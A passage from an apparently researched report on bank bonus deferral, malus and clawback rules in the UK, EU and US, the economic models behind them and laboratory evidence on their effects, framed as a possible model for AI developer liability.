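# Clawbacks, deferred pay and escrow as a model for AI developer liability

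## How deferral, malus and clawback rules work in finance

Since the financial crisis that began in 2007, regulators in many countries have set rules on when and how banks may pay bonuses. Under these rules, a bank holds back part of a senior employee's bonus for some years, cancels it if things go wrong in the meantime, and in some cases demands back money it has already paid. The rules are meant to deal with losses that appear only after a bonus has been paid. A banker who makes a large, risky loan in 2004 brings in fees and interest that year and collects a bonus on them early in 2005. When the borrower defaults in 2008, the banker has spent the bonus and may well work elsewhere, and the loss falls on the bank's shareholders and creditors, or on taxpayers if the government steps in.

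A bonus paid at the end of the first year can reward a banker as much for a bad loan as for a sound one, because the two can look identical at that point. This can happen even when the banker was honest and careful.

*Deferral* means paying part of a bonus years after the bank awards it. That part *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, usually in yearly slices. *Malus* means cutting or cancelling deferred pay before it vests, and *clawback* means recovering pay the employee already has. A *trigger* is an event that allows the bank to apply malus or clawback. The strictest rules cover only *material risk-takers*, the employees whose decisions can significantly change the bank's risk.

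Malus and clawback differ greatly in practice, although people often use the terms interchangeably, as do some official documents. A bank applies malus by keeping money it already holds, whereas clawback requires it to recover money from someone who may have spent it and may hire a lawyer.

Deferral, malus and clawback act on a person's pay, while fines, damages and forfeited deposits come out of a company's assets. When a court orders a bank to pay damages, the shareholders bear the cost and the trader who caused the harm may lose nothing. A clawback takes the bonus from the trader but returns it to the bank, so customers who lost money through the trader's decisions get none of it. Bonus rules therefore protect outsiders only if they lead bankers to avoid causing harm in the first place.

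### From the 2009 standards to the UK code

The common template dates from 2009, when the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, issued general principles in April and added numbers in September. *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) called for banks to defer a substantial share of variable pay, "such as 40 to 60 percent", for senior executives and other employees with a material effect on risk, and a higher share for the most senior and best paid. The deferral should last at least three years, and the pay should vest no faster than pro rata, so a three-year deferral releases at most a third each year. A substantial part of variable pay, for example more than half, should come in shares or something linked to them.

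Two further provisions have lasted. If the firm or the business line made a negative contribution in any year before vesting, the bank was to take back the unvested part, without having to show that the employee was at fault. The text calls this clawing back, but the term today is malus. Employees also had to promise not to hedge, since a banker insured against losing a bonus has little reason to care about losing it.

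The standards were not binding until national regulators wrote them into their own rules. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, brought a remuneration code into force in 2010 and revised it for 2011. The revised code required banks to defer at least 40% of a material risk-taker's bonus, or 60% of a bonus of £500,000 or more, over three to five years.

At that stage the UK code covered deferral and malus. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that now supervises banks, later added a duty to recover vested bonuses. The duty covered bonuses awarded from 1 January 2015 and ran for seven years from the award, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014). The regulator had first proposed six years from vesting, or nine years from the award for the last part of a bonus deferred over three years. It also dropped one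 of its proposed grounds for clawback, a downturn in the results of the firm or the business unit. Under the current rules, a UK bank can therefore cancel unpaid bonuses because of bad results but has no duty to reclaim paid ones for that reason alone.

A year later the regulators lengthened some deferral and clawback periods. For performance years beginning on or after 1 January 2016, senior managers (people in roles that the regulator approves individually, such as chief executive or chief risk officer) had to wait seven years to receive all their deferred pay, and none of it could vest in the first three. Risk managers had to wait five years and other material risk-takers three. CMS Law-Now (2015) described the three-year period as a concession, because the regulators had originally proposed five. The clawback period stayed at seven years but could now run to ten if regulatory proceedings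 were under way.

The rules still left a gap when bankers changed employers. A bank that hires from a rival often "buys out" the deferred bonus the banker forfeits by leaving, and the replacement award was unaffected by anything that later came to light at the old bank. The regulator was concerned that buy-outs "allow employees to avoid the proper consequences of their actions" (quoted in HSF Kramer, 2016). For buy-outs agreed from 1 January 2017, the new employer must first receive details of the old award, and the contract must let it reduce or reclaim the replacement if the former employer finds grounds for doing so.

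### Whom the UK rules reach, and on what grounds

Banks identify their own material risk-takers, under the regulator's guidance. These include directors, senior management, heads of control functions and important business units, and anyone able to approve or veto large loans or trades. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to consider the top 0.3% of earners, and to include people such as foreign exchange traders who can affect the bank's risk without having a formal limit. Material risk-takers who earn no more than £660,000 in total, with no more than a third of it variable, are exempt from deferral and have shorter clawback periods.

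For those fully within the rules, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2025) gives three grounds for malus:

- reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error by the employee;
- a material downturn in the financial performance of the firm or the business unit;
- a material failure of risk management in either.

Clawback applies on the misbehaviour-or-error and risk-management grounds, but not on the downturn ground. The duty to apply it is also stronger than for malus. A bank "should" reduce unvested pay when a ground for malus arises, and failing to do so counts only as evidence that it broke a more general rule. For clawback, it "must make all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount, including from people who have left.

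The term "material error" is important for anyone who wants to apply these rules to other industries. It covers an honest person who got something badly wrong, but does not clearly cover one who took a reasonable gamble and lost. Under the rule text, the bank decides which of the two happened.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to consider cutting the pay of employees who did not cause a failure but knew of it, or could reasonably have been expected to know, and did too little about it. The same goes for senior staff responsible for the firm's culture and strategy, and for those who ran weak controls. The bank again decides how much to cut, weighing factors such as fines, losses, harm to customers and damage to reputation, without a set formula. While an investigation is open, the bank should freeze the vesting of all the employee's awards.

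### The EU rules and the bonus cap

EU law followed the same template and makes up to 100% of variable pay subject to malus or clawback. Since amendments took effect at the end of 2020, EU banks have had to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of their material risk-takers, and 60% of particularly large ones. The deferral must last at least four years, or five for the directors and senior management of significant banks.

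From 2014 the EU also capped bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed, which the 2009 standards did not require. The UK, then a member, had to apply the cap. Under the PRA Rulebook, raising the limit needed the support of 66% of the shares represented in the vote if at least half of all shares were represented, and 75% otherwise. Banks could count up to a quarter of an employee's variable pay at a discount towards the limit, provided that this part was paid in shares or similar instruments deferred for at least five years.

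A cap on bonuses can weaken deferral rules, because a bank that may not pay a large bonus can raise the salary instead, and malus and clawback don't apply to salary. UK regulators made this argument when they proposed to abolish the cap in 2022. They added that salaries are hard to cut in a bad year, so the cap left banks less able to absorb losses. The PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration Structures* shows the cap provisions deleted as of 31 October 2023, while the EU keeps its cap. UK banks must still set an "appropriate" ratio between fixed and variable pay, with enough salary that they could pay no bonus at all.

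### The shorter UK deferral of 2025

Two years later the UK shortened deferral. In November 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority proposed five years for senior managers and four for other material risk-takers. The final rules, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), went further and set a minimum of four years for both groups. The first part of a senior manager's deferred pay can now vest after one year instead of three, and banks no longer have to make employees hold deferred shares for another six to twelve months after vesting. Together, these changes cut a senior manager's wait for the last of their deferred pay from as much as eight years to four.

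Banks used to defer 60% of any bonus of £500,000 or more. They now defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above that. The clawback period for these employees is still seven years from the award, extendable to at least ten for senior managers.

The new rules apply to performance years starting after 16 October 2025. Banks may also apply the shorter deferral to the performance year in progress on that date and to unvested bonuses from earlier years. By contrast, when the UK introduced clawback, it exempted bonuses already awarded.

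The regulators argued that shorter deferral would make the UK more competitive by bringing it closer to most other countries with such rules and helping its banks recruit. In its *October 2025 UK Bankers' Remuneration Rules Update* (2025), ISS, a company that advises shareholders on how to vote, interpreted the change as a pivot towards competitiveness. The regulators also cited evidence on how long the bad outcomes of risky decisions take to come to light. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that in recent years 70% were discovered within four years, but fewer than half within three, so it rejected a request for a three-year minimum.

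The 70% figure supports the four-year rule less well than it seems to. Deferred pay vests in slices, so three years after the award only the last quarter is left to cancel. Yet by the regulator's own count, more than half of bad outcomes had not yet surfaced three years after the decision. The award comes some months after the decision, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. Such an analysis also misses outcomes that nobody has discovered yet, so slow failures are probably under-represented and the true share that surfaces within four years is probably below 70%.

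The regulators accepted that more failures might now emerge after the money has vested. They responded that banks can freeze vesting during an investigation and can cut any other unpaid bonus the person has, including one for a different year. Freezing helps only if the bank suspects something before the money vests, and cutting other bonuses helps only if the person still has unpaid bonuses at that bank.

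### The United States

In the US, by contrast, the two federal rules in force on recovering executive pay address false financial statements and have little to do with risk.

The older one, still in force, is section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It applies when a public company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct. Even if the misconduct was not their own, the chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonus or share-based pay they received in the twelve months after the company first published the false figures, along with any profit from selling the company's shares in those months. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can enforce the section, so shareholders cannot sue under it.

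SEC Rule 10D-1 is wider in most respects. The SEC adopted it in October 2022 to implement section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the financial crisis, and listed companies had to have recovery policies by 1 December 2023. The rule applies even without misconduct. If a company has to restate its accounts because of a material error, it must recover from its current and former executive officers any pay they received over the previous three completed financial years above what they would have earned under the corrected figures.

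Suppose an executive's contract pays $1 million if profits reach $500 million and $600,000 if they reach $400 million. The company reports $500 million, pays the executive $1 million, and later finds that profits were only $400 million. The executive must repay $400,000, with no deduction for tax already paid, even if the mistake was innocent. The company may not insure or indemnify the executive against the loss. It can decline to recover the money only in a few cases, such as when recovery would cost more than the amount owed. A company that fails to comply can lose its stock exchange listing.

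Rule 10D-1 applies to all listed companies, not just banks. But it covers only pay tied to financial results or the share price, and only when the accounts were wrong. If a bank reports its profits correctly, pays bonuses on them and fails two years later because of bad loans, it cannot recover those bonuses under the rule.

The rule requiring companies to recover pay is still in force. On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed a broad cut in what companies must publish about executive pay, mainly by limiting the tables to the chief executive and the chief financial officer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the current disclosure requirements stay in effect while the SEC takes comments. The proposal deals with disclosure, and the duty to recover pay does not depend on it.

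Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act was meant to produce an American counterpart to the UK code. It covers financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016) summarises it as requiring regulators to jointly prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to material financial loss. Congress gave six agencies until 21 April 2011 to write the rule, but they still have not written it.

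Regulators have tried three times to write a joint rule on incentive pay, starting with a proposal in 2011. A second proposal, in 2016, was much closer to the European model. The largest institutions would have deferred 60% of senior executives' incentive pay for four years and kept it open to clawback for seven years after vesting. In May 2024, four of the six agencies proposed the 2016 text again. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, and because the statute requires a joint rule, the four agencies could not publish the text in the Federal Register for formal comment. The law firm Venable's *Irregular Time* (2024) called it a "quasi-proposed rule".

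Since then the effort has stalled. *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a blog post for pay advisers, reported that the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has urged all six agencies to finish the rule, and its *Bank Regulation* (2025) tracks their replies. In December 2025 the SEC told the GAO that it could not act alone and considered the matter closed on its side. In February and March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration had nothing new to report. The Federal Housing Finance Agency was ready to resume work "when all of the agencies are amenable", and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said it was still committed and consulting.

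The audit began with three banks that failed in early 2023. Between January 2021 and March 2023, their top executives received about $130 million in stock awards and disposed of about $214 million of stock, and one of the banks paid bonuses on the day it failed. This looks like a clear example of the timing problem. The GAO also found that pay packages at the failed banks closely resembled those at eight similar banks that survived. Incentive pay made up a median of 86% of total pay at the failed banks and 83% at the other eight, and all of the packages had features meant to restrain risk. Pay structure alone therefore does not explain why these three banks failed and the others did not.

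### One bonus, year by year

Suppose a large UK bank awards a senior manager a £1 million bonus under the rules in force since October 2025 and does only what those rules require.

The bank defers 40% of the first £660,000 of the £1 million award (£264,000) and 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000). It therefore defers £468,000 in total and pays £532,000 immediately. The deferred part vests in four equal instalments of £117,000, one on each anniversary of the award. At least half of the award must be in shares or similar instruments, but since 2025 the bank has been allowed to concentrate these in the deferred part. If it puts all £468,000 into shares, only £32,000 of the immediate payment must also be in shares, and the manager receives £500,000 in immediate cash, before tax. Under the previous rules, the bank would have deferred £600,000 and paid half of the remaining £400,000 in shares,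 leaving £200,000 in immediate cash.

Suppose a large loss then emerges that can be traced to something the manager approved in the year for which the bonus was awarded. The table shows the most the bank could take from the manager, valuing shares as of the award date.

| When the loss appears | Not yet vested | Already the manager's | If results simply turned bad | If there was misbehaviour, material error or a material failure of risk management |
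|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year two (18 months after the award) | £351,000 | £649,000 | Cancel up to £351,000 | Cancel up to £351,000 and reclaim up to £649,000 |
| Year six (5½ years after) | Nothing | £1,000,000 | Nothing | Reclaim up to £1,000,000 |
| Year twelve (11½ years after) | Nothing | £1,000,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

In year two, only one of the four slices of deferred pay has vested, and the bank freezes the other three while it investigates. If it concludes that the manager made a sensible decision and the market turned, it can still cancel the unvested £351,000, because a material downturn is a ground for malus, but it can't recover the £649,000 already paid or vested. If it finds a material error, it can also claw back the £649,000. The unvested shares have probably already lost value without any decision by the bank.

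By year six everything has vested, so the manager keeps it all if the loss was just bad luck. If the loss involved error, misbehaviour or a failure of risk management, the bank can try to claw back the full £1 million, even if the manager has retired, but it has to collect the money and may settle for less. Under the seven-year schedule that applied before the 2025 reform, with five slices of £120,000 vesting from year three to year seven, the bank would still have held £240,000 at this point and could have cancelled it because of the downturn alone.

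The clawback window closes seven years after the award. The bank can extend it to at least ten years, but only if, before the seven years are up, the bank or a regulator has begun an investigation and the bank has notified the manager. If a loss first comes to light after the seven years, the bank therefore cannot claw back the award unless the contract sets a longer period. It can instead cut another bonus, if the manager still works there and has one outstanding.

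US rules would treat a $1 million bonus for an executive officer at a listed US bank differently. If the bank's accounts were correct, neither section 304 nor Rule 10D-1 would require any of it to be repaid in any of these years, however bad the decision was. If the bank restates its accounts in year two, Rule 10D-1 requires it to recover the part of the bonus that resulted from the incorrect figures. By year six, the bonus falls outside the rule's three-year look-back, and any recovery would depend on the bank's own policy.

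## What economic theory predicts about delaying pay

Economic models do not support a general rule that shortening the deferral of pay, as the UK did in 2025, makes senior managers less careful. A longer deferral has opposing effects on the incentive to be careful, and the bank's shareholders can change the rest of the pay package in response.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) sets out these effects in a model of one bank and one manager. The manager decides at the start how carefully to manage risk. Being careful takes effort that nobody else can observe, and it lowers the bank's failure rate for years afterwards. While the bank survives, it earns the same income whether the manager was careful or careless, so the only evidence about the manager is that the bank has not yet failed. Shareholders choose a date and pay the manager a bonus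 then if the bank is still in business. If it has failed, the manager gets no bonus but doesn't have to pay anything.

### A bonus of fixed size

Suppose first that the size of the bonus cannot change. The bank fails at a rate of 2% a year if the manager was careful and 6% a year if not. The manager discounts future money at 10% a year, so £100 due in a year is worth about £90 today. A bonus due after T years is then worth exp(−0.12T) of its face value to a careful manager and exp(−0.16T) to a careless one. The difference is what the manager gains by being careful:

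gain from care, as a share of the bonus = exp(−0.12T) − exp(−0.16T)

| Wait | Chance the bank survives, careful manager | Chance the bank survives, careless manager | Value today of £1 due then | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 94% | 90p | 3.5% |
| 4 years | 92% | 79% | 67p | 9.1% |
| 5 years | 90% | 74% | 61p | 9.9% |
| 7 years | 87% | 66% | 50p | 10.5% |
| 20 years | 67% | 30% | 14p | 5.0% |

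A bank's survival after one year is weak evidence that its manager was careful, because a careless manager's bank is nearly as likely to survive that long. Survival for twenty years is much stronger evidence, but the manager values a pound paid after that delay at only 14p, and even a careful manager has a one-in-three chance of losing the bonus. The gain from delaying pay peaks at about 10.5%, with a delay of a little over seven years.

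The curve is fairly flat near the top, so cutting the wait from seven years to four reduces the incentive by only about an eighth. When the peak comes depends heavily on the manager's impatience. At a discount rate of 20% instead of 10%, it comes at about four years. The calculation assumes that the manager knows the two failure rates. A manager who wrongly believes the bank is safe either way sees no gain from taking care, however long pay is deferred.

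### When shareholders can rewrite the contract

In practice shareholders can change the bonus, so they can get the same care under any deferral rule. Suppose being careful takes effort that the manager would pay £10,000 to avoid. With the failure rates above, the bonus must be at least about £288,000 to make care worthwhile if it is paid after one year, about £101,000 after five years, and about £200,000 after twenty. A deferral rule therefore changes how careful the manager is only if it changes the level of care shareholders want to pay for.

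Hoffmann and colleagues assume that shareholders, left alone, want too little care. Lenders expect the government to rescue a failing bank's creditors, so the bank can borrow cheaply however risky it is, and taxpayers bear part of the cost of failure. A deferral rule leaves that problem in place but raises the cost of any contract that would otherwise have paid out sooner. In the model, this extra cost works like a tax on the level of care the contract would have produced. Shareholders demand more care if the tax falls more heavily on low care than on high care.

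For example, shareholders might prefer to pay after three years if they want moderate care and after five if they want high care. A four-year minimum makes moderate care more expensive to encourage but doesn't change the cost of encouraging high care, so shareholders move towards high care. If high care called for earlier payment than moderate care, the same rule would move them towards moderate care.

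To see which case applies, start from the condition under which the manager chooses a given level of care:

value of the bonus to the manager × informativeness of survival = marginal cost of care

The first term is what the bonus is worth to the manager today, allowing for the wait and the risk of losing it. Informativeness is the proportion by which a little extra care raises the chance of surviving to the payment date. It is zero at the start and grows with time. Shareholders who want more care must therefore offer a more valuable bonus or delay payment until the evidence is better.

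A good outside offer takes away the first option. If a hedge fund wants to hire the manager, the bank's package must match that offer and compensate for the effort of being careful. Shareholders have no reason to go higher, so the outside offer sets the package's value and they can get more care only by paying later. Because high care then always goes with late payment, a minimum wait slightly longer than the bank would have chosen makes the manager more careful, and this is the only case in which moderate deferral reliably helps.

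Managers without such offers are harder to predict. The bank already pays them more than it needs to keep them, because a smaller bonus would not induce enough care. Shareholders can get more care with a bigger bonus, a longer wait or both, and the cheapest choice depends on how evidence of carelessness emerges over time. In one family of failure patterns Hoffmann and colleagues study, a slightly longer wait increases care if the effect of care on the failure rate grows over the years, reduces care if that effect fades, and makes no difference if it is constant. In the constant case, the cheapest wait, in years, is one divided by the gap between the manager's and the shareholders' discount rates. A gap of 25 percentage points gives four years, whatever level of care the shareholders want.

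Very long deferral reduces care in every version of the model. More care requires a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs more to delay. A bank that wants no care can pay a flat salary, which the rule does not cover. As the minimum wait lengthens, shareholders move towards a flat salary, and in the limit they stop paying for care. The result depends on delay being costly, either because managers are impatient or because they dislike uncertainty. If delay cost nothing, shareholders would wait until all the evidence was in before paying the bonus.

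When managers have good outside offers, excessive deferral should lead to higher upfront wages. Once the deferral passes a certain length, shareholders start adding guaranteed pay to make up for a bonus that the manager now values less. A regulator could therefore watch for rising upfront wages. Some banks did raise pay after longer deferral.

The effect of longer deferral also depends on who makes the outside offer. If it comes from another bank under the same rule, longer deferral makes that offer less attractive too, so the current employer is under less pressure to match it. Traders can often leave for hedge funds, while executives in traditional banking are more likely to move to another regulated bank. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that a single rule for traders, managers and chief executives will backfire for at least some of them. The UK's uniform four-year minimum is open to that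 objection.

### Clawing back bonuses and base pay

In the same model, requiring clawbacks as well as deferral changes nothing. The clawback that Hoffmann and colleagues analyse is what the UK calls malus, and the bank's failure triggers it. Shareholders who have to wait four years to pay a bonus will already make it depend on the bank surviving that long, because survival is the best evidence available to them.

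This conclusion assumes that shareholders keep their word and that failure is public and unmistakable. A real board might relent when it had to cancel a colleague's bonus. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that if boards cannot commit to long-term contracts, regulation could bind them and make some levels of care cheaper to obtain. They also assume that the clawback period equals the deferral period, so their finding does not cover the UK duty to pursue vested pay for years after the last instalment.

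When a deferral rule becomes tight, shareholders cut the manager's bonus and raise base salary, which the manager keeps whatever happens to the bank. The package still matches the manager's outside offer. If clawback also covered salary, shareholders could not do this, because the whole package would have to depend on the bank's survival while still being worth as much as the outside offer. A manager with that much at stake will take at least a certain level of care, and shareholders could not induce less without breaking the rule or losing the manager. The rule would thus set a minimum standard of care, even though nobody can observe care directly.

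UK regulators have considered extending clawback to fixed pay, but the theoretical case for it rests on strong assumptions. Managers must have good outside offers, which stop shareholders from shrinking the whole package. The regulator must know how quickly evidence of carelessness emerges to set the right clawback period. The manager in the model also cares only about the average value of pay and so would accept a package with no guaranteed pay, whereas a real employee with a mortgage might refuse it or demand much more money.

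### Capital requirements and deferral

Deferral changes the manager's pay, but the underlying problem in the model lies with the shareholders. A capital requirement addresses that problem directly by setting the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from shareholders instead of lenders. The more of their own money shareholders have in the bank, the more they lose when it fails and the more care they want from the manager. In the model, the subsidy from expected bailouts is proportional to the share of funding that is debt, so raising capital from 10% to 20% of funding cuts debt from 90% to 80% and removes a ninth of the subsidy at a given failure rate.

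Hoffmann and colleagues find that capital requirements and mandatory deferral are partly interchangeable. Where outside job offers are good and capital is above a certain threshold, a well-chosen deferral period can produce the best level of care achievable when nobody can observe it. Within that range, the lower the capital requirement, the longer this period must extend past the payment date shareholders would have chosen themselves. Below the threshold, shareholders gain so much from risk that deferral alone cannot produce that level of care, and regulators would also need a clawback that reaches base pay.

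Any cost of failure that falls on other banks, borrowers or depositors instead of shareholders has the same effect as a bailout. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's owners would spend too little on preventing harm from an unsafe system if they expected others to bear part of it. Deferring staff bonuses would not change that expectation.

### A model that favours caps over deferral

Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan (2016), in *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking*, find that a cap on bonuses can reduce risk but deferral does not. Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, expect a cap to backfire, because in their model shareholders need large bonuses to induce high care.

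In the model by Jokivuolle and colleagues, the banker chooses how volatile the bank's earnings are and receives a fixed share of any profit but bears no share of a loss. The bonus therefore works like a call option, whose holder gains if the price of an asset rises but can lose only what they paid for the option if it falls. Like an option, the bonus is worth more when earnings swing more widely.

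A cap on the bonus can change this. Suppose the banker gets 1% of profits and can choose between two strategies, each with two equally likely outcomes. The safer one earns £60 million or £140 million, and the riskier one earns £250 million or loses £50 million. Both average £100 million. Without a cap, the expected bonus is £1 million from the safer strategy and £1.25 million from the riskier one. With a cap of £500,000, the safer strategy always pays £500,000 and the riskier one pays it only half the time, so the banker prefers the safer strategy.

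Calculating the bonus over a longer period has a weaker effect. If a bank is equally likely to gain or lose £100 million each year, a 1% annual bonus is worth £1 million on average over two years. A single bonus on the combined two-year result is worth £500,000 on average, because a loss in one year can cancel a profit in the other. The banker still gains from volatility, though less than before, and so has no reason to reduce it if doing so involves any expense or trouble. Jokivuolle and colleagues assume that it does, since the bank has to sell assets that are hard to sell, change its systems and go against its habits.

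To estimate these effects, they used 2004 to 2006 data on 85 US banks and their chief executives' pay. They assumed that each chief executive was already taking their preferred level of risk at the end of 2006, and that lowering risk costs as much as raising it. Under these assumptions, a cap equal to salary reduces the volatility of earnings by 13% on average, with estimates from about 8% to 20% depending on the form of the cost. Delaying pay by two or five years has no effect.

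Responses vary widely around the average, from banks that shed all their risk to banks that do not react at all. The cap has almost no effect on the ten riskiest banks and none on the five big investment banks in the sample, which include Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. In the model, these banks face very high costs of changing course, which outweigh the incentive that the cap creates. A regulator worried mainly about the most dangerous banks would therefore get little from the cap.

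Jokivuolle and colleagues define deferral as calculating the bonus over a longer period, and they leave malus and clawback out of their model. Their finding on deferral is therefore narrower than its wording suggests, and it does not cover the UK approach of cancelling a bonus already awarded. Even in their model, deferral can reduce risk if the banker is risk-averse and the cost of reducing risk is low enough.

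The model holds the pay contract fixed, except in one test where banks raise salaries to compensate for the cap. The cap still works on average in that test, slightly better than it does without the salary increase. But a bank could also make the bonus rise faster with profits until it reaches the cap, which would restore some of the reward for taking risks. Whether caps or deferral look better depends partly on the problem a regulator wants to solve. A cap helps when a banker deliberately seeks volatile results, but does harm when the problem is getting someone to put effort into controls.

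### Competition for bankers

The test with higher salaries does not account for the UK regulators' objection to the bonus cap, which was that salaries are hard to cut in a bad year. *The Case For Intervening In Bankers' Pay* (Thanassoulis, 2011) models banks of different sizes bidding for teams of bankers. Bonuses don't motivate anyone in the model, but the banks still prefer to pay entirely in bonuses because their pay bill then falls when investments do badly.

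Pay is large enough for this to matter. In a sample of 21 big banks, most paid staff the equivalent of more than 20% of shareholders' equity every year in the decade before the crisis, and the highest figure exceeded 90%. Thanassoulis also estimated that a 20% cut in pay in 2009 would have helped the Swiss bank UBS as much as more than 1.5 percentage points of extra Tier 1 capital, the core shareholders' money that regulators count.

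A bank that tries and fails to poach another bank's staff still drives up what that bank has to pay them, which raises its risk of default. Thanassoulis finds that a mild cap on a bank's total bonuses, set as a share of its balance sheet, reduces this pressure. The cap binds first on the smaller bank trying to poach, which would have to offer a salary as well as a bonus and so bids less. A strict cap forces employers to pay salaries too, and these fixed costs can raise the risk of default. The analysis assumes that banks fully control the risks their staff take, so it leaves out the gambling that Jokivuolle and colleagues study.

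Competition can also explain why a well-run bank might not defer enough pay. In *Industrial Structure, Executives’ Pay And Myopic Risk Taking* (2011), Thanassoulis considers executives who can improve this year's results at the expense of next year's. Suppose that doing so raises the chance of earning this year's bonus from 60% to 70% and lowers the chance of earning next year's from 60% to 40%. If this year's bonus is £100,000 and the executive discounts at 10%, next year's must be at least £55,000 to remove the incentive. At that level, the executive would gain an expected £10,000 this year (10% of £100,000) and lose an expected £11,000 next year (20% of £55,000), which is worth £10,000 today.

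That protection costs the firm £5,000, because it pays £55,000 for a promise that the executive values at £50,000. When rivals bid up pay, both bonuses have to grow, and so does this extra cost. The damage from short-term risk-taking depends on the firm's size, so it doesn't grow with pay. Above some level of pay, even a competent board acting in the shareholders' interest would drop deferral and accept the risk, because that costs the firm less. Chemla, Rivera and Shi (2021), in *Equilibrium Executive Compensation*, find a similar spillover in a different model, where one firm's higher pay forces others to raise their own managers' pay and to pay it earlier.

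Competition pushes firms away from deferral most strongly when the leading firms are close in size, because the nearest rival can afford to bid almost as much for an executive. Thanassoulis calculates that the sixth- to tenth-largest US financial institutions together held half as much in assets as the top five in 1970 and nearly 90% as much by 2007. The argument depends on incentive pay having to rise with total pay, which follows from his assumption that better-paid executives demand more money for the same effort. If the cost of effort were a fixed sum, competition would not have this effect.

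Thanassoulis concludes that regulators can rule out excessive risk-taking by requiring firms to defer enough pay. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise find that a moderate deferral rule works when competition for staff is strong, provided that much of the competition comes from employers the rule doesn't cover. However, they would limit how long firms must defer bonuses, because very long deferrals will lead firms to compete for staff with guaranteed salaries instead.

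## Evidence on whether the rules changed bankers' risk-taking

In laboratory experiments, people who can lose a bonus after a later loss choose safer investments. The effect largely disappears when the bonus also depends on reaching a high target or beating colleagues. At real banks, researchers have found clear changes in pay but much weaker signs that the banks took less risk. All of this evidence concerns penalties on a person's pay rather than on a company's assets.

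### Malus in the laboratory

Regulators have never assigned malus to bankers at random, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed at the same time. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England that did use random assignment.

Participants first chose one of six assets in which to invest an imaginary inheritance, with no bonus at stake. This gave the researchers a measure of how much risk each person would take with their own money. They then assigned participants at random to one of three bonus schemes and asked them to choose from the same six assets on behalf of an imaginary bank. The schemes were:

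- a proportional bonus, which rose with the asset's return and fell to zero if the return was negative;
- the same bonus with a maximum;
- the same bonus with malus, so that the participant received it only if the asset also avoided a loss in the next period.

Participants on the proportional bonus took more risk with the bank's money than with their own. The cap and malus groups chose high-risk assets less often than the proportional group did. In a later task, participants earned the bonus only if the return exceeded a high target. More participants in every group then chose high-risk assets, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

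An invented example shows why. Suppose an employee can choose between two assets. The safer one has a 95% chance of gaining £2 million and otherwise loses £1 million. The riskier one has a 60% chance of gaining £4 million and otherwise loses £5 million. The bank would prefer the safer asset because it earns £1.85 million on average, while the riskier one earns £400,000. The employee's bonus is 1% of any gain. Under malus, the employee keeps the bonus only if the same asset makes a gain again the next year, when the odds are the same.

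| Bonus scheme | Average bonus from the safer asset | Average bonus from the riskier asset |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of any gain | £19,000 | £24,000 |
| With a cap of £20,000 | £19,000 | £12,000 |
| With malus | £18,050 | £14,400 |
| With a cap, and only if the gain exceeds £3 million | Nothing | £12,000 |
| With malus, and only if the gain exceeds £3 million | Nothing | £14,400 |

Malus cuts the average bonus from the riskier asset by 40% and the bonus from the safer one by only 5%, so the employee switches to the safer asset. With a £3 million target, the safer asset can never earn a bonus, so the riskier asset is the employee's only way to earn one, even though malus still makes it less attractive.

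The experiment had a small sample and low stakes. *Changing risk-taking*, a 2024 paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports 173 participants, recruited through a university laboratory and from master's courses in finance and management. Each received £10 for taking part and a bonus of up to £32.

The experiment also measured effort, since a bank needs its staff to search for good projects as well as avoid bad ones. Participants could reveal up to 24 more assets, one for each sum they did correctly by hand. Harris and colleagues found that 19.3% of the cap group attempted no sums, compared with 8.8% of the proportional group and 6.8% of the malus group. A cap limits what participants can earn by finding a better asset, while malus lets them keep the full reward if they avoid a loss. The result fits the prediction by Hoffmann and colleagues that a cap discourages care when care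 takes effort. But with fewer than 60 people in each group, the difference between the cap and proportional groups is only about six people.

### Paying people to beat their colleagues

Banks often base bonuses on how an employee performs compared with others, so the employee's target depends on how well the others do. In the example above, if a colleague chooses the safer asset and gains £2 million, the employee can beat that only by choosing the riskier one.

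In 2020, Harris, Tanaka and Soane tested relative pay on 253 university students, according to City AM's *Bank of England paper says banker bonus cap can reduce excessive risk-taking*. Participants took more risk when their bonus depended on outperforming their peers than when it depended only on their own results. Both the bonus cap and malus reduced risk-taking when participants were paid for their own results, but had much less effect under relative pay.

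Participants on relative pay took less risk when they could earn the bonus only if their team avoided a loss, possibly because a gamble that helps someone beat a colleague can also push the team into a loss and cost that person the bonus. The result gives some support to the UK's downturn ground for malus, which also depends on a group's results and can punish people who did nothing wrong.

The two experiments also suggest that a bank could comply with every rule on malus and still encourage gambling through its targets. In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues therefore advise regulators to assess the incentives in the whole pay package as well as compliance with individual rules.

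### Deferral and negative bonuses

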